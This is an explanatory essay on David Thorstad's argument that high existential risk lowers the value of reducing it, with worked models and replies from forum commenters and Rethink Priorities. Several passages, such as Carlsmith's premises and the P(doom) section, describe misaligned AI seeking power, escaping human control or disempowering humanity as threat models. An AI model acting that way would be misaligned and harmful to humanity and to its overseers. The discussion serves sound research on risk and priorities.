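# Replies to David Thorstad's time of perils challenge

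## Thorstad's argument that high risk lowers the value of reducing it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many philosophers, and many people in effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good), think that reducing this risk matters far more than almost any other cause, because humanity might last for millions or even billions of years and a catastrophe now would mean losing all of that future. Many of them also think the risk is high. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020), and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date.

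David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and now teaches at Vanderbilt University, thinks these two beliefs are in tension. Thorstad first set out the argument in a March 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. A post with the same title appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in August 2022, and the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* later accepted a revised version, *High risk, low reward* (2023). All three use the same central models.

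Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk is very high, and the worked examples set it at 20% per century. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that efforts to reduce existential risk have astronomically high expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thorstad argues that pessimism is at best irrelevant to the thesis and usually weakens the case for it, even though people usually have more reason to act against a probable threat than an improbable one. If so, as a short summary also titled *High Risk, Low Reward* points out, many people in this debate have been helping their opponents, because a higher estimate of the risk usually weakens the case for reducing it.

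Thorstad grants many of his opponents' assumptions. He accepts standard expected utility theory, judges actions by their consequences, and allows that every additional happy life makes the world better. Pessimists about existential risk who share these assumptions still have to address his mathematical argument that high risk lowers the value of reducing it.

### The Simple Model

The starting point is a model that Thorstad takes from Ord and Tom Adamczewski. It has three assumptions: every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same existential risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is then

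V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v. Ord's estimate of one in six is for a single century, whereas the model applies the same risk, r, to every century. This is a much stronger claim, and critics have challenged it.

Now suppose that some action X cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. With f = 10%, a risk of 20% becomes 18%. Every term in the sum contains the chance of surviving this century exactly once, and X raises that chance from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The whole sum therefore grows in the same proportion, which gives an identity that *High risk, low reward* derives in an appendix:

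V[X] = V[W] × fr/(1 − r)

Substituting V[W] = v(1 − r)/r gives V[X] = fv, which does not depend on the level of risk, r. A higher r means that there is more extinction to prevent this century, but also that the future one saves is likely to be short, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Halving risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

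Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. A project that cuts the risk by one trillionth would be worth one trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

### Changes to the model that do not help at 20% risk

With r = 20% and f = 10%, the factor fr/(1 − r) in the identity is 0.025, so the cut in risk is worth one fortieth of the expected value of the world, V[W]. The cut can therefore have astronomical value only if V[W] is astronomical, but the constant high risk that the pessimist assumes keeps V[W] small.

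One complaint is that risk reduction shouldn't be measured in fractions, since going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. Thorstad reruns the calculation for absolute cuts, in which X lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points, f. The value becomes fv/r, which is worse for the pessimist. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when risk is 20% and 0.5v when risk is 0.2%. The value still can't exceed v, because f can't exceed r.

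A more promising change is to assume that the future gets better, since later centuries may hold more people who live longer and happier lives. If the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, a 10% relative cut at 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If it is worth N² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5v. *High risk, low reward* adds a cubic case, which one might expect if humanity spread through space in every direction at a fixed speed, and gets 60.5v. Growth therefore makes the cut more valuable, but it does so far more when risk is low. At a risk of 0.2%, the same three figures are 50v, 49,950v and about 75 million v. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic, since demographers expect the population to shrink and an expansion that starts late adds little if humanity probably won't survive to see it. Several critics reply that value could grow much faster and sooner than this.

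The last change is to suppose that an action today lowers risk in every future century by a fraction f. Its value is then f/(1 − f) × v/r. This has no upper limit, and an action that permanently eliminated risk would have infinite value, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that would do so. Partial cuts have much more modest values. At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45v, because it still leaves a 2% risk per century, at which the expected value of the future is only 49v.

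### A short perilous period and lasting safety

The case for reducing existential risk does work if one is pessimistic about the near future and optimistic about everything after it. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a stage at which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Civilisations that learn in time survive. Thorstad follows Sagan in calling this stage the time of perils. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low, lasting level if humanity survives a short dangerous period.

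Let N be the number of centuries for which risk stays at r, and let r_l be the post-peril risk, the risk per century after that. Let V_SAFE be the value of a world that faces only the post-peril risk. By the Simple Model's formula, V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period. It cannot exceed fv, so it hardly matters. The part after the plus sign is the gain from reaching safety. X raises the chance of surviving all N centuries by fr(1 − r)^(N−1), and surviving them is worth V_SAFE.

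If r = 20%, f = 10%, the perilous period lasts two centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.01%, then V_SAFE is (0.9999/0.0001)v, or 9,999v. The gain during the perilous period is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)v = 0.036v. The gain from reaching safety is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 9,999v, or just under 160v. The total is about 160v, whereas the Simple Model valued the same cut in risk at 0.1v.

With a perilous period of 50 centuries and everything else the same, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of reaching safety. The prize is as large as before, but the chance of it now adds less than 0.004v, and the total is back to 0.1v. Thorstad's table gives the value of the same 10% cut for other combinations, always with 20% risk during the perilous period:

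| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(Both papers attach the figure of 160v to a post-peril risk of 0.1% in their prose. The formula and the table give 16v there.)

So the pessimist needs both a short perilous period and very low risk once it ends. A fall from 20% to 1% would be a huge achievement by ordinary standards, but it would make the cut worth at most 1.6v. Reaching 0.01% means dividing the risk by two thousand. *High risk, low reward* illustrates why the period must be short by comparing someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance on every day of this year. If survivors can expect a long and happy life, it makes sense for the first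 person to spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and would do better to make the remaining days good.

If both conditions hold, the conflict between pessimism and the astronomical value thesis can disappear. With N = 2, the chance that a relative cut in risk determines whether humanity survives the time of perils is proportional to r(1 − r), which rises with r until r reaches 50%. Someone who expects a two-century time of perils can consistently say that high risk makes a given relative cut more valuable. Much of the later argument is therefore about whether the time of perils hypothesis is true.

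### Routes to safety without AI

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on the pessimist. Pessimists say that risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall two-thousandfold has to explain how humanity will learn to manage the technologies it invents.

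Sagan and Ord put their hope in growing wisdom. Thorstad mainly objects that neither says much about how this would happen, so the papers consider particular virtues. Suppose humanity becomes more united, and governments start to care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unification would enlarge their constituencies less than sevenfold. For a country with 5%, the increase would be twentyfold, which would give its government at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. That large increase is still orders of magnitude too small. Governments could also become more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

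Settling other planets would make humanity much harder to wipe out, and Thorstad agrees that it would sharply reduce natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. But pessimists' high estimates of existential risk come mostly from other dangers. Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in ten thousand over the next century, against one in six for existential risk as a whole, so eliminating them would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. He puts climate change, which a second planet might also help with, at one in a thousand. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and from AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take over the Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars, or that people able to infect everyone on Earth could not get the pathogen to a neighbouring planet.

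Spreading to different star systems would eventually lower the risk, because settlements would have years of warning if nothing travels faster than light. Thorstad accepts this but expects it to take many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, a delay of even two millennia lowers the best figure in the table to 3v. His objection is strong against anyone who relies on Mars alone for a quick two-thousandfold fall in risk, but weaker against someone who expects settlement to spread far beyond Mars within a few centuries.

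The argument Thorstad rates most highly comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption goods, C, and one that produces safety goods, H, which range from pollution control to secure laboratories. The chance of catastrophe at any moment is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), so it rises with C and falls with H. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and staying alive becomes worth more to them. A society that allocates its resources optimally will therefore move workers and scientists into the safety sector, even if it cares little about the distant future.

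The outcome depends on how ε compares with β. When ε is moderately larger, risk first rises with growth and later falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have proposed the same pattern for pollution. When ε is much larger and returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

Thorstad has two doubts. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, but pessimists mostly fear technology. Aschenbrenner's proofs do not automatically carry over to technology, because it is an input to both sectors, and research meant to provide safety can itself be dangerous. For example, protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, and Ord and others worry that somebody could use the same technique to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Second, Thorstad questions the word "optimally", because safety is a global public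 good that every country would like the others to pay for, and short election cycles favour the present over the future. Pessimists themselves complain that the world badly underfunds work on existential risk.

A later version of the model answers part of this criticism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, agree with Thorstad that people had largely asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence. They make risk depend directly on the level of technology and on a policy that gives up consumption for safety. Every technological advance makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, yet optimal policy can still reduce risk fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving indefinitely, if the benefit of extra consumption falls steeply enough. They believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. That seems right about the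 role of consumption, but the worry about optimal policy remains, because the fall in risk still depends on a planner who responds sensibly to the danger. The chance of surviving indefinitely can also be positive but very small, and each further century at 20% risk reduces it by a fifth.

Each paper mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example through a single entity that governs civilisation and can manage existential risks, but sets the question aside as too large for one paper. The forum post likewise limits its negative verdict to arguments that do not appeal to AI. That is a big exception, since AI is also one of the main reasons pessimists think present risk is so high.

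## Replies about growth, falling risk and P(doom)

Most people who replied to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the arithmetic but disputed the inputs. Some thought the future could become valuable much faster than Thorstad assumed. Others thought risk would fall, and gave reasons that appear in neither paper.

### How fast value could grow

Mark Xu, commenting on the 2022 forum post, thought the growth models were too modest by many orders of magnitude. Humanity captures a tiny share of the sun's energy. If value rises in proportion to the energy a civilisation uses, a century in the distant future could be worth more than a billion times as much as this one. Xu expected that a civilisation seeking resources would expand extremely fast and then run out of places to go, so value per century would rise steeply and then level off.

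Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered growth of this shape, and invited Xu to work through it. He pointed to his own calculations that, at 20% risk, the 10% cut is worth only 60.5v under cubic growth, but about 1,085v if value grows with the fourth power of time and about 24,000v if it grows with the fifth. He added that many economists would reject a model with sustained cubic growth, and that those who use one usually mean it to describe the very long run, which a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to reach.

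These curves are still much slower than what Xu had in mind. Even fifth-power growth makes the tenth century only 100,000 times as valuable as the present one. Suppose instead that each century is worth v until century t, and a much larger amount L from then on. By Thorstad's own identity, the plateau adds this much to the value of a relative cut f:

fL(1 − r)^(t−1)

Suppose the risk is 20% per century, the cut is 10%, and value plateaus at 10⁹v. If humanity reaches the plateau in century 10, the cut is worth about 13 million v. If it takes until century 50, the cut is worth about 1,800v. If it takes until century 100, the plateau adds only 0.03v to the 0.1v that the cut would be worth without growth. The gain shrinks this quickly because each century of delay removes a fifth of it.

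The result therefore depends on how fast value grows. A billionfold rise over a thousand years needs average growth of about 2.1% a year. That rate is ordinary for a modern economy, but nobody knows whether growth could last that long or whether value would keep pace with it. So constant high risk does not by itself rule out astronomical value. Thorstad's other claim still holds, however. At a risk of 0.1%, the same plateau in century 10 would make the cut worth 99 million v, so the optimist still gets about seven times as much from it as the pessimist.

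### Survival as evidence of low risk

Another commenter objected to treating the risk in each century as independent of the risk in the others. The risk in the 80th century from now only matters if humanity has survived the 79 before it. A world that has lasted that long is probably one where the risk was low all along, and it will probably stay low. Similarly, the commenter said, if a sports team is expected to win 30% of its games and wins more than half, it was probably better than expected. A model that didn't account for this gave three of the 30 teams in that year's NBA less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning as many games as they did.

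For example, suppose you think the true risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Your estimate for this century is the average, about 10%. Humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries if the risk is 20%, and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%. If humanity does survive that long, the probability that the risk is 20% falls from 50% to about 10%, and your estimate for the next century falls to about 2%. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a forum post about a similar mistake, concluded that civilisation's expected lifetime may be much longer than a constant rate suggests.

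This is a good objection to estimating the length of the future from an average risk, but it does much less to show that reducing risk is more valuable. Risk is constant in each of the two worlds, so the Simple Model applies to each, and a relative cut is worth fv in both. Here that is 0.1v in each world, so the average is also 0.1v. The expected value of the world has risen to about 500v, but nearly all of that comes from the world where there was hardly any risk to remove.

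Putting the average risk of 10% and the average value of 500v into Thorstad's identity gives 5.6v, which is 56 times too much. A commenter who was otherwise critical of Thorstad passed on a warning that people may make this error by combining large risk cuts from doomed worlds with vast futures from safe ones. The true value is large only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

That is the time of perils hypothesis again. Thorstad seems happy with this result. When a reader objected to applying Ord's estimate to every century, Thorstad agreed that the definition of pessimism was a bit misleading. He wrote that one way to read the paper is that pessimists should probably believe in a time of perils.

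### Shulman's case for lasting safety

Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, listed reasons to expect the risk of extinction to approach zero within a few centuries. Shulman was replying to that forum post, which argued that humanity can expect only about 8,200 more years because old threats persist, new ones keep arriving and dangerous technology keeps getting easier to obtain. A reader copied the comment to the discussion of Thorstad's post because it bears on the same question.

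Some of the reasons concern particular dangers. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter that followed. Local production would let industry recover after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on one planet. The last two reasons are more general. AI systems that share human goals could block those that don't, and they could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable condition of this kind.

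One reader doubted that friendly AI could fend off rogue AI so reliably, and thought this danger alone might leave a risk of 1–5% per century. Even at 1%, the 10% cut would fall far short of astronomical value. Someone replied in the same discussion that rogue systems are most dangerous today because they have so much room to multiply, and that once friendly systems have filled that room, with perhaps trillions of them for every human, a new rogue system would be hopelessly outnumbered. Another reply put the remaining risk at around one in a million per century, excluding the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody might switch off. At that risk, and with a perilous period of two centuries, the cut would be worth about 16,000v.

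Xu also thought that a two-thousandfold fall in risk was less remarkable than it sounds, because engineers have reduced the failure rates of computers and aeroplanes by more than that. The comparison seems weaker than Xu suggests, because engineers can learn from failures, whereas nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Thorstad responded by asking for a mechanism that would produce such a fall. He said that for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever, risk generally has to keep falling exponentially or faster, and at a high enough rate. Strictly, the risks of all future centuries only have to add up to a finite number. A slower decline, such as one in proportion to the inverse square of time, meets that condition, though it would still need a mechanism to produce it.

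Shulman's comment puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%, and cites a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman to argue that this is enough without certainty. Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that people who are unsure which discount rate is correct should use a rate close to the lowest plausible one for the distant future. High rates shrink distant benefits to almost nothing, so nearly all of the expected value comes from the cases where the rate is low.

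The same is true of survival. Suppose there is a 50% chance that risk stays at 20% forever and a 50% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. In the first case humanity will almost certainly die out within 50 centuries, so almost all the long futures occur in the second. Doubt about lasting safety therefore halves the value of the 10% cut, from about 160v to about 80v. Averaging the two long-run rates and applying the resulting 10% risk to every century would reduce it far more.

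Economists have argued about whether Weitzman was right. Christian Gollier showed that comparing projects by their future values instead of their present values gives the opposite result, a discount rate that rises towards the highest possible one. That dispute is about investments. To find the chance that humanity survives to some date, the rules of probability require averaging over the possible levels of risk.

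The more serious problem for Shulman is whether safety would last. Thorstad wrote in reply to another commenter that risk might fall by four orders of magnitude but occasionally return to today's level or worse, because there will be more dangerous technologies and more irresponsible leaders. If the post-peril risk is 0.01% but returns to 20% in one century in every hundred, the value of reaching safety drops from 9,999v to about 480v, and the cut is worth less than 8v. So Shulman's argument depends heavily on the claim about permanently stable policies, and much less on the defences against particular threats.

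### Settling space

Thorstad had accepted that spreading to other stars would eventually make humanity safer but expected it to take millennia. One commenter thought the number of self-sustaining colonies could double every century. Thorstad pointed out that this would mean more than a million settled planets in twenty centuries, although the nearest star system is over four light years away. The commenter answered that colonies could also be on asteroids or in artificial habitats, and that about ten might be enough to deal with any catastrophe that wasn't deliberately aimed at all of them.

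The two also disagreed about pandemics. The commenter expected a Mars settlement to have airlocks, constant monitoring and plenty of warning if people on Earth started dying. Thorstad replied that a visible outbreak wouldn't kill everyone on Earth either. He said the pessimist must be thinking of something like a virus that infects everyone before anyone notices and only then becomes deadly, and that such a virus might well reach Mars. The commenter thought more colonies would still help, because the virus would take longer to infect them all, which would give people more time to find it.

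In general, many independent groups are hard to wipe out. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives a model in which the risk falls exponentially as the population grows, which leaves a real chance of surviving indefinitely. The result may fail if disasters grow with the population or strike different places together. Xu made a similar argument from independence and conceded a similar exception, that more people means more danger if any one person can destroy everything.

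Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, asks whether war would be such an exception. Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres, two critics of space expansion, have warned of conflict between planets. Rendall accepts that many settlements might be vulnerable but doubts that all would be, because great distances make war slow and probably pointless and give the target time to prepare. Energy weapons might work across the inner solar system, but he asks whether they could work between stars at all. A commenter on Thorstad's post was less hopeful, arguing that sending weapons over such distances is probably feasible but building trust over them is hard.

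I find the case for settlement persuasive for accidents and for disasters that stay in one place. It is weaker when the threat is an intelligent adversary, which is what many pessimists fear most.

### AI as a single trial

In a second critique the following week, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argued that a constant rate is the wrong way to describe the danger from AI. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that constant rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which Rendall thinks is much too low.

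A rate of this kind suits dangers like asteroids and nuclear war, where every extra year of exposure adds to the total risk. Superintelligent AI might instead be a transition risk, which humanity faces only while moving from one condition to another. If we survive its arrival, the danger may be over. People may also never be able to build such a system. Whether they can is a single uncertain fact about the world, so we don't face that uncertainty afresh every century. Rendall quotes the economist Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial.'"

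This is a strong reason not to multiply AI risk century after century, but lasting safety also requires the other dangers to go away. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and, by Thorstad's count, the other human-made risks at 8.6%. If the AI risk comes only once but the others return every century at 8.6%, the expected value of the future after surviving AI is only about 10.6v. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth is then worth about 0.1v, the same as in the Simple Model.

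Rendall answers that a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might neutralise the other risks. Space settlement or some unforeseen development might have the same effect. Rendall puts a probability of 5–10% on something ensuring humanity's long-term survival and describes the figure as a subjective judgement. One of Thorstad's commenters thought this was a lot to expect of AI, which would have to keep to good values for millions of years and coordinate with AI systems in distant colonies that might have different values.

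Rendall also argues that the assumed starting level of risk may be too high. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Stern exaggerated it at least tenfold, and most disasters, including nuclear war, would probably leave some people alive. These are fair points against a high constant risk of extinction, but they are little help to someone who wants to remain a pessimist, because they make pessimism less plausible.

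### What P(doom) implies for AI safety work

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that high risk lowers the value of reducing it. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum post, showed that whether this gives people with a high P(doom) less reason to work on AI safety depends on how long the danger lasts.

Grilo differentiated the gain from reaching safety, r(1 − r)^(N−1) × fV_SAFE, with respect to r and found that it increases with r as long as N is less than 1/r. At Ord's risk of one in six, a relative cut becomes more valuable as risk rises if the perilous period is shorter than six centuries. The table gives r(1 − r)^(N−1), the part of the formula that depends on the level of risk:

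| Length of perilous period | r = 20% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| N = 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| N = 5 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.00009 |

If AI is a single trial and success brings lasting safety, N is 1 and r is P(doom). The same relative cut in risk is then worth four and a half times as much to someone with a P(doom) of 90% as to someone with a P(doom) of 20%, because it removes more percentage points. A cut of one tenth, for example, removes nine points at 90% and two at 20%. Each percentage point is worth the same to both people: one hundredth of V_SAFE, or about 100v if the post-peril risk is 0.01%.

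If the perilous period is longer, a percentage point of risk reduction is worth less at high P(doom), because humanity also has to survive the later centuries. If N is 2, the chance of reaching safety makes it worth about 80v at a P(doom) of 20% and 10v at 90%. If N is 5, it is worth about 41v at 20% and 0.01v at 90%.

So a pessimist who expects one trial has no reason to give up on AI safety just because P(doom) is high. Whether they have reason to do more depends on how much the work achieves. Someone may put P(doom) at 90% because alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, looks extremely difficult, and in that case a given project will probably lower it by fewer percentage points. The outlook is much worse for someone who expects the trial to repeat. One commenter who works in AI thought that systems could escape human control in any century for as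 long as humans remain much less capable than the systems. At a high P(doom), that view makes Thorstad's argument very hard to resist.

The work also has to prevent a catastrophe, not just delay it. A commenter on Shulman's argument pointed out that if ten billion people are alive, postponing extinction by one second adds only 317 years of human life. A pause in AI development could be very valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but otherwise humanity would face the same risk later.

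High P(doom) matters more for the choice between AI safety and work on other existential risks. The philosopher Adam Elga worked out a case in which humanity has to survive two independent risks. Reducing one risk by a percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by a point multiplied by the chance of surviving the other. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving pandemics, reducing AI risk by a point does about 24% more good than reducing pandemic risk by a point. If P(doom) is 90%, it does about ten times as much good, because nine times out of ten a humanity saved from a pandemic would not survive AI.

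## Rethink Priorities' reports on the time of perils

The forum discussion left people with very different estimates of how likely lasting safety is, and no common way to work out what each estimate implied. In late 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to provide one in *The CURVE Sequence*. CURVE stands for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck introduced the series in *Causes and uncertainty*. They wanted to test two common beliefs, that people who want to do good should maximise expected value and that doing so means putting existential risk ahead of every other cause, including global health and animal welfare.

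Some of the reports look at alternatives to maximising expected value, such as giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Three others bear directly on Thorstad's argument. Arvo Muñoz Morán calculated the value of reducing risk in twenty possible futures, David Bernard examined what would have to be true for AI to end the time of perils, and Laura Duffy asked whether the case for reducing risk holds without counting the far future.

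### Twenty possible futures

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model that Thorstad took from Ord. It runs in years instead of centuries, so it can represent a danger that arrives within a decade, and both risk and value can change from year to year. If r₁ is the risk in the first year and v₁ the value of that year if humanity survives it, the expected value of the world is

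V[W] = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

An action cuts the risk by a fraction f for some number of years, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. The action's value is V[W] with it minus V[W] without it. The unit of value is one year of human life at its 2023 level, so one v equals a hundred units.

In one worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year for the 9,900 years after that. The future is then worth about 5,117 years. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the chance of surviving them by about 0.56%, so it is worth 0.56% of 5,117 years, or 28.6 years.

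The twenty futures combine four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, decline gradually, fall once after a time of perils, or fall and then rise again for a second dangerous period. Muñoz Morán calls these dangerous periods great filters, a term from the economist Robin Hanson. Value can stay constant or grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube. It can also follow a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially and then levels off at a cap. The table gives the value, in years, of a 0.01% relative cut in risk that lasts five years:

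| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 203 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The top left figure is Thorstad's result again, since 0.0005 years is just 0.01% of five years. A time of perils makes the cut about 18 times as valuable if value stays constant. Cubic growth then multiplies it by another six million, but cubic growth without a time of perils brings it only to 0.3 years. The logistic column is the exception, because there the cut is worth 180 years even at constant risk. That fits Xu's point that value could rise steeply before humanity's luck runs out. (Muñoz Morán's prose puts the effect of cubic growth at 11 million and the highest value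 of a cut at two billion years. The full table of results supports neither figure, and its highest value is about 2.5 million.)

A second filter lowers the value by only about a fifth. This eases the worry that dangerous times might return once, but does little to answer Thorstad's worry that they might keep returning.

Muñoz Morán also stresses how long a reduction in risk lasts. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. Extending a reduction in risk from five years to fifty makes it nine or ten times as valuable. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for longer than that, because politics and technology change and because somebody else would probably have done the same thing later. One reader suggested friendly AI and settlements on other planets as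 exceptions. Muñoz Morán agreed that either could reduce risk for a long time but thought that no single project was likely to bring them much closer.

A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, goes further and treats the effects of an intervention as fading to nothing over a few years or decades. That is plausible for the reduction in risk, but if the reduction prevents an extinction, the benefit lasts as long as humanity does. A brief reduction is also worth much more if the danger is concentrated. If the whole 20% risk came in the next five years instead of being spread over a century, a five-year reduction would be worth about twenty times as much. People who see AI as a one-time danger therefore have less reason to worry about how long an intervention's effect on risk lasts.

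### The risk that never goes away

The most important assumption, which the table holds fixed, is that risk never falls below 0.01% a year in the time of perils scenarios. When Rethink Priorities posted the report on the forum, a reader pointed out that at that level of risk, humanity would have about one chance in 10⁴³ of lasting another million years. The reader thought this amounted to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible.

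A risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% per century. In Thorstad's table, a 10% cut is never worth more than 1.6v when post-peril risk is 1%, so small constant-value figures are to be expected. Another reader cited a guess from the discussion of Shulman's comment that long-run risk might be one in a million per century. With that figure, the cut in the table would be worth about 90 years at constant value instead of 0.009. Under cubic growth, it would be worth about 10¹⁶ times as much as before if growth could continue for that long, because the value of a safe future would rise with the fourth power of 1/r. Muñoz Morán accepted that a much lower floor might be more realistic, but added that risk could also rise and warned against relying on any particular set of numbers.

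The floor also keeps the results finite. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the world is finite if risk settles at some level above zero and value follows one of the five paths. The proof fails if risk decays to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes from the finite results that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot outweigh all the others. This doesn't follow, because finite values can still differ greatly. A one-in-a-million credence in the time of perils with cubic growth contributes 0.055 years to the value of the cut, about a hundred times what the cut is worth if risk and value are constant.

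Uncertainty about the floor can also make the expected lifetime infinite. A reader gave the example of someone who thinks every constant level of risk per century from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), and adding up these chances over all future centuries gives an infinite expected lifetime. A relative cut in this century's risk would still be worth only fv, for the same reason as in the earlier case of two worlds with different constant risks.

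### Bernard's eighteen premises

Since so much depends on the time of perils, one would like to know how likely it is. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, takes up the version that Thorstad set aside, in which AI is both the main danger and the way out of it. The argument has four main claims, which Bernard divides into 18 premises:

| Main claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 1. Developers will be able to build capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation. 2. There will be strong incentives to deploy them. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI will seek power after deployment. 5. Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are significant but won't destroy humanity first. |
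| Aligned AI will bring risk down to a very low level and keep it there | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It can eliminate the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control it. 11. There are no unknown dangers. |
| The future will then be very long, large and good | 12. Aligned AI will produce a lot of value. 13. Human lives will be good. 14. Animal lives won't be too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives won't be too bad. 16. Humanity won't meet aliens. |
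| Morality gives this future overwhelming weight | 17. The value of a world is the sum of the value of the lives in it. 18. Future lives count almost as much as present ones. |

The first five premises come from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Bernard gives reasons to doubt all 18 but assigns no probabilities. When a reader asked which were weakest, Bernard named the premises that AI could remove the other risks and the risk from misaligned AI, and that it would stay aligned almost indefinitely. Bernard thought the least plausible premise was that no unknown dangers lie ahead.

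The doubt about other risks is strongest for engineered diseases. Either defence has to remain at least as easy as attack, which nobody can know in advance, or AI has to stop people from using the weapons. That might require more surveillance than people would accept. Wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Bernard also mentions supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, which an AI might be able to predict but not prevent. These matter less because, on Ord's estimate, natural risks would add only about 0.01% to the post-peril risk even if AI did nothing about them, and at that level Thorstad's table still gives up to 160v.

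To prevent later misaligned systems from taking over, the aligned AI would need a lasting advantage over them. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, suggests that a dominant AI could keep such an advantage. Bernard finds this speculative and asks how capable the AI would need to be and how much freedom people would have to give up for its protection.

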